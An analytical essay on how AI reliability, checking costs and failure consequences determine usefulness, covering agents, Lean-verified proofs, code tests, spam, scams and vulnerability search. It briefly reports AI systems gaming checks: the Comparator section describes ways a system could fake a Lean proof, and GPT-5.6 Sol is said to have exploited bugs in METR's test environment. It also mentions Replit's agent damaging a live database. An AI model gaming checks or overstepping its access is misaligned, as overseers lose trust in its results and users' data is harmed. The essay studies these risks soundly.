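Nobody could demonstrate the aviation target by testing alone, because it would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation standards therefore also require flight-critical software to behave deterministically and its makers to specify the conditions it will operate in. An AI agent meets neither requirement, because its behavior varies from run to run and it may encounter any web page or request. It is also unclear whether an agent has failed when it gets the right result by breaking a rule.

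The Princeton tests are also much too small to certify an agent for high-stakes work. They consist of 191 tasks run five times each, or 955 runs. Passing all of them would show only that an agent fails less than about 0.3% of the time, assuming the five runs of each task were independent.

The authors say they might be too pessimistic, since agents would be perfectly reliable within three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

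### Doctors and lawyers who did not wait

Epic's sepsis tool belongs to an older generation of medical AI, which predicted one thing and reached doctors through their hospital. Hospitals were already using the tool when it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, so those hospitals had adopted it without good evidence that it would work for their patients. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless use it to explain why hospitals are cautious. When the tool fails to flag a case, little changes if staff are still watching for sepsis as before, but the patient can die if staff have come to rely on the alerts. False alerts take up their attention either way.

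The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that tools like this are the wrong evidence. The group, which forecasts very fast progress in AI, wrote the essay as a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In the essay's account, a medical director buying a prediction tool for a hospital in the 2010s had to sit through long meetings, pay a company millions, hire experts to connect the tool to the hospital's systems, and send doctors to be trained. A doctor can start using a chatbot without any of these steps or anyone's permission, and people often use chatbots against company policy.

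The essay cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a 2024 study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group thinks the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative ones.

These figures count everyone who uses a chatbot, whatever they do with the answer, so they are stronger evidence against the idea that professionals avoid unreliable tools than against the claim about delegation. A San Francisco Bay Area doctor who co-wrote the essay says that he and his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask whether it has any red flags or whether they have missed anything.

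A doctor who does this has already made the decision. If the model misses a danger, the patient gets the treatment already planned, and if it raises a false alarm, the doctor loses a little time, so L is close to zero. If a query takes a minute and a useful warning saves an hour, the doctor gains from asking even when only one query in 50 produces such a warning.

The AI Futures Project is still right that this use matters, because it can change a patient's treatment even though no hospital committee approved the model. The use may also become riskier as doctors get used to it. A doctor who expects the model to catch his mistakes may check his own plans less carefully, so a danger the model misses is more likely to reach the patient.

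Some lawyers have already relied on chatbots without checking, and had to admit citing court cases that the chatbots had made up. They could easily have looked the cases up. Suppose that looking up a case takes five minutes, and that citing an invented one loses the lawyer the equivalent of 100 hours of work in penalties and lost clients. Checking is then worthwhile if more than one citation in 1,200 is false. Even if a chatbot got 99.9% of citations right, one in 1,000 would be false, so the lawyer should look up every one.

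These lawyers delegated work to a tool that wasn't reliable enough to do it, though they probably didn't think of this as delegating. So widespread use doesn't prove that a tool is reliable enough for how people use it, because some users may have misjudged the risk or not yet been caught.

### Supervision at the most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be among the most important early adopters of AI, because they are lightly regulated and very good at using it. This should also make them the most likely to be able to delegate long tasks to AI already.

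OpenAI says its researchers use agents heavily. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Across the research organization, agents put in 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But in September 2026 the company also reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

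Agents working without help therefore accounted for less than half of the successes. It is harder to tell how much supervision the others needed, because one short correction counts the same as an afternoon of guidance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) notes that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. A person who corrects such an error in time can save a task that would otherwise fail.

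OpenAI has adopted agents very quickly, but it doesn't trust them to work alone on long tasks. Its researchers still set priorities and judge the results. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that unreliability doesn't prevent rapid adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it limits delegation. A company has to pay the people who supervise agents, and the number of supervisors limits how many tasks it can run at once.

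Ordinary firms were more cautious. Fortune (2025) described a survey in which 9% of organizations had fully deployed AI agents and half were piloting them or exploring uses. Most were not ready to let agents make unsupervised decisions affecting finances, customers or staff at scale. A mistake in such a decision can cost the firm far more than the agent saves.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

An agent therefore needs near-perfect reliability to be useful only where it acts before anyone checks its work and a failure does hundreds or thousands of times as much harm as a success does good. Otherwise an agent that fails on one task in ten, or even on most tasks, can be worth using. Rabanser and colleagues similarly write that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable on its own. Their second claim is too general, because a 90%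 success rate is enough for an unsupervised agent if a failure does less than nine times as much harm as a success does good.

As with the fraudster, the person who chooses to use a system may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. In 2024, the New York City government launched a chatbot to advise businesses. It consistently gave illegal advice, and when ten journalists asked it the same question, it gave them different wrong answers. A business owner who followed the advice, rather than the city, would have been breaking the law.

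Courts can instead make the operator pay for an AI's mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, so he bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral. The airline refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims made after travel. When he sued, it argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that he should have checked the information elsewhere. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages. If the airline had won, its customers would have paid for the chatbot's mistakes, and it would have had much less reason to care how often they happened.

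## Code and mathematical proof: useful work that tolerates many failures

An AI system can fail on most of its attempts and still be worth using if someone can check its output with little effort before relying on it. Air Canada's customer bought his ticket before anyone had checked what the chatbot told him. Mathematical proof is the clearest example of work where such checks are possible, and much of programming comes close.

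In the generate-and-verify approach, an AI system produces many candidates, and a test, a proof checker or a person keeps only those that pass. This makes a high pass@k useful, because the check picks out the attempt that succeeded.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians have to read them closely to find mistakes. Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code, so a computer can check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe how an AI system can use Lean on unsolved problems.

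Someone writes the conjecture in Lean, using definitions from its mathematical library, and a mathematician confirms that this version matches the problem. The AI system then writes a proof or disproof and tries to compile it. If a step doesn't follow, Lean reports an error. The system revises the proof and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of time or money. If it succeeds, it submits the file, and a separate program called Comparator checks it on a clean installation of Lean that the AI system cannot access.

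Comparator is needed because a false proof could compile on the AI system's own machine. The system could change a definition to make the conjecture trivially true, prove a similar but easier statement, or assume the result as an axiom. Comparator requires the statement and every definition behind it to match the originals, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof through the kernel, the part of Lean that decides whether a step is valid. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress and built the test, acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false proofs to get through extremely rarely.

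Failed attempts harm no one and nobody has to read them, so L and v in the break-even formula are both close to zero, and the success rate only has to exceed c/V. If an attempt costs $300 and a proof is worth $30,000 to whoever is paying, one success in 100 attempts is enough to break even.

### Two problems out of 68

Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. For Epoch's test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He looked for problems whose solution would earn a human mathematician a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each made one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

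A 3% success rate would be too low for almost any task delegated on trust. At that rate, each solution to an open problem costs roughly $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom suggest may be a modest price if the problem is important.

Epoch let Astra make further attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, including the original run, Astra solved five of the problems.

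| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the question is how much smaller the largest number in a set of the same size could be. Erdős conjectured that it could be smaller by at most some fixed factor. Astra showed that it can be smaller by any factor if the set is large enough.

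The results resemble the pattern METR found with GPT-5. Astra solved two problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others, so retrying made a difference on only three. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, against roughly $20,000 for the original run. Each of the three extra solutions therefore cost about $67,000, although some of that money went on solving the same problems again. As with an attacker's choice of targets, solving any one of the 68 problems costs much less than solving a particular one.

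The tally has since risen quickly, and by 29 October 2026 mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The feedback speed limit doesn't apply to proofs, because a developer can test thousands of them without harming anyone.

### The checked and unchecked parts of OpenAI's release

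On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results, largely the work of an unreleased model. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

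OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. If all the claims are correct, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it worked on. The success rate is low again, but this time much of the output had not gone through a proof checker before publication.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest were prose arguments, and OpenAI warned that some might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean would have rejected a formal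 version of that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, clarify claims or correct a citation.

Three withdrawals in 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors people had found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean verification will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof.

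Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results.

Mismatches do occur. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. One of these problems used the word "density" without specifying which of several technical meanings applied. The agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. All the proofs were valid, but whether the agent had solved the problem was a matter of interpretation.

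A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and released a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result is probably right, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper can't rely on the Lean proof to show that the paper's argument is correct.

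Checking a formal statement is far less work than checking a proof, and a person has to do it only once per problem. In Epoch's test, once reviewers had approved 68 statements, they could ignore hundreds of failed proof attempts.

### When the check makes mistakes

Most checks are less strict than Lean's. A test suite, for example, runs parts of a program and compares the results with the correct ones. A coding agent makes a change, runs the tests, reads which ones failed and tries again. If it never gets them all to pass, the developer discards the change, and the software that customers use is unaffected. Replit's agent did so much damage because it was working directly on the live database.

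Tests work particularly well when a developer is translating an existing program into another programming language. The old program provides the right answer for any input, so the developer can generate as many tests as needed. For a new program, somebody has to decide what the right answers are, and the tests cover only the situations that person thought of, so a faulty change can pass.

Suppose an AI system's output is correct with probability p. A correct output passes the check with probability s, and a wrong one passes with probability f. Out of N outputs, Np are correct and Nps of these pass, while N(1 − p) are wrong and N(1 − p)f of these pass. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

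ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If 10% of the system's changes are correct, and the tests accept 90% of correct changes and 5% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 changes the tests accept 90 correct ones and 45 wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted changes are therefore correct, which is much better than 10% but too low to install them without a further check. The table shows how this proportion varies when s, the share of correct changes that the tests accept, is fixed at 90%.

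| Outputs that are correct | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A better check can make up for a much worse AI system. If a system is right once in 100 attempts and the check lets through only one in 1,000 wrong outputs, about 90% of the accepted outputs are correct. If a system is right half the time but the check lets through one in 20 wrong outputs, the share is only slightly higher, at about 95%.

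The formula also applies to the bill payer, whose agent had to be right 99% of the time before she could let it pay bills unchecked. An agent that is right only half the time would meet that standard if an automatic check passed 90% of correct payments and no more than 0.9% of wrong ones. Someone would then have to test the check as thoroughly as she would otherwise have had to test the agent.

Rejecting correct outputs does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because it mainly forces the system to make more attempts. But it can still make a check useless. Each problem in another Epoch collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has a custom program that checks answers. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems because their programs could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

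### Why more attempts can make things worse

If a check sometimes accepts wrong outputs, more attempts won't fix the problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed this in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), which examined whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying a programming problem until its code passed the tests. They used two standard sets of short programming tasks whose tests were known to miss some mistakes, then judged the accepted programs with more thorough tests.

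Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the tests. Extra attempts couldn't remove these errors, so even with unlimited attempts, a weak model could not match a sufficiently strong model's first attempt. When a wrong program was more harmful than no program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

An invented example shows why there can be a best number of attempts. Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks. On 50 of them it succeeds half the time, and on the other 50 it never succeeds. The tests again pass 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, 86% of the accepted outputs are correct. If the agent instead tries each task up to 50 times, stopping when an output passes, it gets an accepted output on 96 tasks, but only 49% of these outputs are correct. The extra attempts were mostly on tasks it couldn't do, where any output that passed was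 wrong.

The models in that study are old, but the arithmetic still applies to any check with an appreciable f. f may now rise as models become more capable, because a system that looks for flaws in its tests will pass them more often than one that simply makes mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, exploited bugs in METR's test environment. Comparator's designers assumed that the AI system would try to cheat. With a check that strict, the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found almost disappears, so Epoch could let Astra keep trying.

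### From code to finished software

Software developers can easily reject a bad change, so one would expect them to find even unreliable AI very useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). But releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

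One possible explanation is that tests show only part of what a developer needs to know before releasing software. A person may still have to decide whether a change is secure, whether colleagues can maintain it and whether users want it. If that review takes as long as before, writing code faster only leaves more code waiting for review. The extra code could also be less valuable, or go into projects that nobody meant to release, and the totals don't distinguish between these explanations. The figures suggest that an easy check on one stage of a job speeds up that stage much more than the whole job.

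### Work that only an expert can judge

Putting a proof into a form that a machine can check can itself take a lot of work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points with an 18-page prose proof. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. Some mathematics is hard even to state with the library's existing definitions.

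Experts have to read proofs written in prose. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from four systems, with two or three referees per submission. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The organizers would need new reviews for every new system, whereas Epoch can rerun its checker with almost no extra work.

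The AI company is often no better placed to judge its own proofs. OpenAI attempted all ten problems in the first round of First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of its proofs were likely correct but accepted that one it had been confident about was wrong. It has been more careful with a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI announced the result in October 2026 but left the proof with a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

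Suppose a specialist needs 20 hours, worth $2,000, to judge a manuscript, and one manuscript in ten is correct. Each correct result then costs $20,000 in reading time on average, even if the AI system writes the manuscripts for free. Few people will pay that for an obscure theorem. A senior mathematician tried to read one of OpenAI's papers on a favourite problem and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin, a colleague of his recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). He might have thrown away a correct proof, but no editor has time to read every manuscript like it.

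Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried the same approach on machine learning research. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show why generating many more candidates would be of limited help. A computer can confirm that an experiment ran, but judging these results took people who had already worked on the question, and they could not read hundreds of attempts.

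### Honest and criminal users face the same arithmetic

A mathematician looking for a proof can use an AI system that nearly always fails, and so can a fraudster. A burglar who uses one to tell whether a house is empty needs it to be usually right, because he discovers a mistake only after acting on it. The purpose of the work affects how reliable the system must be only where it changes the consequences of a failure or how easily someone can check the result.

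It matters who does the checking. A mathematician who uses Lean rejects the failures before anyone else sees them. A fraudster leaves the checking to the people who receive his emails, and they get nothing in return. OpenAI's release fell between these cases. It gave the unchecked manuscripts to mathematicians, who might gain a good deal from the correct ones but had to find the errors in the others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The company would then have had to deal with more of its model's failures itself, which would have given it more reason to reduce them.

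## Spam, phishing and online fraud

Spammers can make money even when almost nobody responds, because emails cost so little to send. Firms that advertise by post need a much higher response rate. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) cite rough estimates that a firm pays at least $250 to post a thousand advertisements and gets about 21 responses, or roughly $12 per response. The evidence for spam was only anecdotal, so they measured a working spam operation from the inside.

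### Twenty-eight orders from 350 million emails

The operation was Storm, a network of computers that criminals had infected with malicious software. Some of the infected computers sent spam, and others relayed instructions to them from the operators' servers. In spring 2008, Kanich and colleagues infected eight of their own machines, which then served as relays. As instructions passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the links in the emails with links to websites they controlled.

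One of these sites copied a Storm-advertised online pharmacy that mainly sold drugs such as Viagra. When a visitor tried to check out, the site showed an error message and the researchers counted an order. Another copied a site that offered software for viewing an electronic postcard from a friend. Storm's version infected the visitor's computer, while the researchers' version only reported that someone had run it. Storm would have sent the same emails without the experiment, so nobody received extra spam.

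| Stage | Pharmacy emails | Postcard emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails Storm tried to send | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Orders, or runs of the software | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy got one order for every 12 million emails. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. Because their relays handled about 1.5% of the network, the researchers estimated that Storm's pharmacy emails earned about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the higher rate, a campaign that never stopped would earn roughly $3.5 million a year.

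A security specialist at IBM claimed that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". That would require Storm's other spam to have earned hundreds of times as much as its pharmacy emails. The security industry's figures for criminal income therefore deserve little trust unless they are based on measurements.

Even $3.5 million a year might not have been profitable. Online pharmacies typically gave the spammer about half of each sale, or $49 per order here, and spam services charged a little under $80 per million emails. At those prices, a spammer needed one order per 610,000 emails to break even. Storm got orders at a twentieth of that rate. The hypothetical fraudster who paid $0.0001 per email and made $50 from each victim had almost the same break-even rate, so he would also have lost money with Storm's response rate.

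Storm kept sending the emails anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so didn't pay the market price. Their evidence is that the campaign targeted almost the same mix of email providers as the postcard campaign, which only the operators had a reason to run. In that case, the operators' main cost would have been the wages of two or three good programmers, and their profit may have been small enough for a modest improvement in defences to threaten it.

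Even spam can therefore have too low a success rate to be profitable. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 orders is a small sample. But their figures show that profit depends heavily on the cost of each attempt. At one order per 12 million emails, those who owned a spam service may have made a decent living, but anyone who rented one would have lost a lot of money.

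### Clicks and stolen money

The two campaigns had similar click rates but very different results. About one pharmacy email in 33,000 led to a visit, compared with one postcard email in 22,000. But one visitor in 12 ran the postcard software, while only one in 376 tried to buy anything from the pharmacy. Per email sent, the postcard campaign was 47 times as successful.

In phishing, a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to get a password or a payment. Even if an experiment found that AI-written phishing emails get twice as many clicks as older ones, the criminal would not necessarily steal twice as much, because the extra people who click may be the ones who become suspicious at the next step.

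Criminals can steal passwords by the million, but to empty bank accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", people who receive the money and pass it on. A criminal gains nothing from a stolen password unless he can move money out of the account irreversibly.

### Why an implausible story can pay

Many frauds require a long conversation with the victim, which takes far more work than sending the first email. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) used this to explain why emails that promise the reader a share of a hidden fortune often mention Nigeria, even though many people associate the country with exactly this scam and the sender could as easily claim to be in Switzerland. On a website that collects such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

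Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the absurd story saves the scammer work. Everyone who replies takes up the scammer's time with further emails and sometimes phone calls. Many people who would answer a plausible email would realize it was a scam before they paid. An absurd email puts them off at the start, so the people who do reply are more likely to pay.

Suppose each conversation costs a scammer $20 worth of time, and each victim pays $2,000. A plausible email gets 1,000 replies and 8 of those people pay, so he spends $20,000 on conversations and collects $16,000. An absurd email gets only 100 replies and 5 of those people pay, so he spends $2,000 and collects $10,000, even with fewer victims.

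In Herley's model, a scammer gains a net G by pursuing someone who pays and loses C by pursuing someone who doesn't. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if the share of people who would pay is above C/(G + C), which is the break-even success rate in different symbols. If the share is lower, the scammer has to choose his targets, and he will pursue some people who won't pay and miss some who would.

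Herley works through an example in which G is nine times C and the scammer, shown one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, picks the one who would pay 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, his most profitable strategy is to pursue 82% of those who would pay and 18% of the rest. If only one in a hundred would pay, it is to pursue 34% of those who would pay and 1.3% of the rest. So when the number of potential victims falls tenfold, the number of actual victims falls 24-fold.

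Herley's explanation fits the emails, but he had no data on how many replies or payments different stories attract. Scammers may also mention Nigeria because they copy each other's emails. Even if his explanation is wrong, anyone who has to spend time on each reply wastes that time on the people who never pay.

### What AI does to the cost of a conversation

Sending an email already cost less than a hundredth of a cent in 2008, so language models can hardly make it cheaper. They could reduce the cost of the conversations much more. If AI cut the cost of each one from $20 to $1, the scammer would earn more from the plausible email ($15,000 from 8 victims) than from the absurd one ($9,900 from 5).

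The AI system could also be worse at the job than he is. If it lost three of the eight people who would have paid him, he would still make $9,000, which is more than the $8,000 he made by answering the absurd email himself. If it lost seven of the eight, he would still make $1,000, but he would be better off writing his own replies if he had the time.

Unreliable AI can reduce a scammer's income. Someone who ignores a mass email was probably never going to pay, but few people keep writing back for two weeks, and a clumsy message to one of them could lose the scammer $2,000. Even then, he loses only money he might have made, and he can start looking for another victim at once.

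In Herley's example with one potential payer in a hundred people, a tenfold fall in the cost of a conversation would raise the share of those payers worth pursuing from 34% to 82%. The scammer would have 2.4 times as many victims but would pursue more than 11 times as many people, because he could be less selective. If AI spreads in this kind of fraud, attempts could therefore rise much faster than the money lost. This assumes the AI system is as persuasive as the scammer.

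Cheaper conversations also make a scammer less likely to run out of money before his first success. Suppose he has $10,000 and one conversation in 1,000 succeeds. At $20 each, he can afford 500 conversations, and there is about a 60% chance that all of them fail. At $1 each, he can afford 10,000, and that chance falls below one in 20,000.

A scammer also has to find out who is likely to pay. According to Herley, if few people fall for a fraud, the scammer needs to choose his targets very accurately to make a profit, but he can only learn to do this by finding many victims. He can't learn much from competitors, who have no reason to share what they know. Overconfidence also reduces his profit. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer overestimates the number of potential victims tenfold, the gain from each fivefold, and his ability to identify them. He makes about one seven-thousandth of what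 he expected.

The feedback speed limit hardly applies here, since scammers can freely experiment on the public. But they can still learn slowly if few attempts succeed. AI makes each experiment cheaper, but it can't make a rare kind of victim more common.

### Tailored attacks on ordinary people

Spam is a scalable attack, meaning it costs almost the same to reach a million people as a thousand. Other attacks take work for each person targeted. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that attackers who use these methods reach so many fewer people that they have to choose targets worth much more than average, and need to be able to identify them. The paper gives this as one reason why close to two billion people could use the internet, often without basic security precautions, while only a small fraction appeared to be harmed each year.

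*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) makes the related argument that an attack on a large population has to make money on average, so a few easy victims aren't enough. Some people use their dog's name as a password, so an attacker who learns the name could occasionally get into a bank account. But he can't tell in advance whose account it will open, and learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

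Suppose, using invented numbers, that the dog's name opens one account in 10,000 and the attacker can steal $1,000 from each account it opens. Each name is then worth ten cents on average. If he pays someone $6 an hour to find the names and each takes five minutes, he spends 50 cents per name and loses money. If an AI system can search a person's public posts for two cents, he makes a profit. He would still profit if the system found the wrong name three times out of four, because each search would be worth 2.5 cents on average.

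Cheaper research on each target may be the largest change that AI makes to fraud. This research used to be expensive enough to protect people who had little to steal, and AI lowers the cost even when its results are inaccurate. The attacker doesn't need to check the names that AI suggests, because he can try them on the bank's login page, which rejects the wrong ones. A bank can stop this attack by locking an account after a few wrong guesses, but that doesn't stop a personalized email that mentions the target's dog.

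People also differ in which stories they believe, and this variety protects them. Another of Herley's calculations compares a case where one kind of attack works on all potential victims with a case where the same number of potential victims fall into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different attack. The attacker's best strategy catches one-seventeenth as many people in the second case, because each attack works on a much smaller share of the people he might pursue. This variety would protect people less from a scammer who could adapt his story to each of them at almost no cost.

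The money still has to leave the victim's account and reach the criminal. Herley (2014) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who prey on internet users have limited gains and real costs, so every part of an attack has to scale. A criminal who uses AI to write to ten thousand people at once can empty only a few accounts at a time if he has just five mules to move the money.

### Which defences cost a scammer most

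The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, such as email filters and browser protections, lie outside the AI model, so they can work even if the model writes perfect phishing emails. Banks can provide another such defence by refusing suspicious payments.

Email filters were already very strict in 2008. When Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to Storm's lists, about one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached an inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Storm's software already varied the wording of each message to get past filters. An AI system could vary it more, but filters can also use evidence that doesn't depend on the wording. For example, 81% of the infected computers that connected to the researchers' relays appeared on a blacklist of known spam sources, most of them before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam.

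Filters didn't stop Storm, but they probably made its business much worse. At market prices, a spammer had to spend about $1,000 on emails to get one pharmacy order worth $49 to him. If filters had let through 20 times as many emails and readers had responded at the same rate, he would have broken even. A scammer who takes $2,000 from each victim could spend $1,000 on emails to find each one and still profit. So filters can drive out people who sell cheap pills by email while leaving more lucrative frauds profitable.

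How much a defence hurts a scammer also depends on how much he has already spent when it stops him. The scammer with the absurd email needs 20 conversations to find one victim. If he also spends $80 on emails and $500 on collecting the money for each victim, and writes his own replies, his costs are $980 per victim and his profit is $1,020. The table shows how different defences change his profit per victim, assuming that an AI system costs $1 per conversation and is as persuasive as he is.

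| Defence | He writes the replies | AI writes the replies |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | $1,020 | $1,400 |
| Filters stop half the emails that now get through | $940 | $1,320 |
| People posing as victims double his conversations | $620 | $1,380 |
| Banks stop half the payments | $40 | $800 |

Better filters cost the scammer only $80 per victim because he has spent almost nothing on the people they protect. Filters would have to stop 93% of the emails that now get through to make his scam unprofitable. Browser warnings about fake websites also act early, before he has put work into a particular victim. Filters are more valuable against an attack that begins with hours of research on one person, because blocking the email wastes that research. They become less valuable again if AI does the research for a few cents.

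People known as "scam-baiters" already pose as victims and draw scammers into long, pointless conversations, mostly for sport. Herley suggested using this as a deliberate defence, because each fake victim makes the real ones harder to find. In one of his calculations, making real victims ten times rarer cuts the number a scammer catches about a thousandfold. But the method works by wasting the scammer's time, so it loses nearly all its effect when AI writes his replies. In the table, the method costs him $400 per victim without AI and $20 with it.

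Banks act last, after the scammer has paid for the emails, the conversations and, in this example, the collection of the money. To make the fraud unprofitable, banks need to stop 51% of the payments if he writes his own replies and 70% if AI writes them. AI therefore makes this defence harder but not useless, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for banks than for the email filters they mention.

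But banks' fraud checks also make mistakes. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's check stops 51% of fraudulent payments and 0.1% of honest ones. It then stops about 20 honest payments for every fraudulent one, and each of the honest customers may have to call the bank to explain an ordinary purchase. Making the same check strict enough to stop 70% of fraudulent payments would normally stop even more honest ones.

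## Finding software vulnerabilities

Someone looking for flaws in a program can test every idea on their own copy without anyone else knowing, whereas a scammer can only find out whether a story works by trying it on a stranger, who may warn the bank.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone use a program in ways its owner never allowed, such as reading private files or taking over the computer. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An AI system can read a program's code and suggest where a vulnerability might be, but the suggestion may be wrong. The user can check it by running the program on a spare machine with the input that should trigger the flaw and seeing whether it crashes. A computer can do this automatically, so the search is another case of generate and verify. A wrong suggestion wastes a little computing time and has no other consequences, so L is zero and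 v is small.

A crash shows that the program has a bug but not that an attacker could use it, whereas a working exploit shows both. The exploit may still fail on a real target with different settings, but by then the attacker has privately discarded most of the AI system's mistakes.

### Hit rates and costs

In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether OpenAI's o3 could find a vulnerability he had already found himself in a file-sharing component of the Linux kernel. Heelan (2025) reports in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he gave o3 the relevant 3,300 lines of code 100 times. It found the flaw in 8 runs, found nothing in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. (These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly wrong.) An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, never found the flaw in 100 runs.

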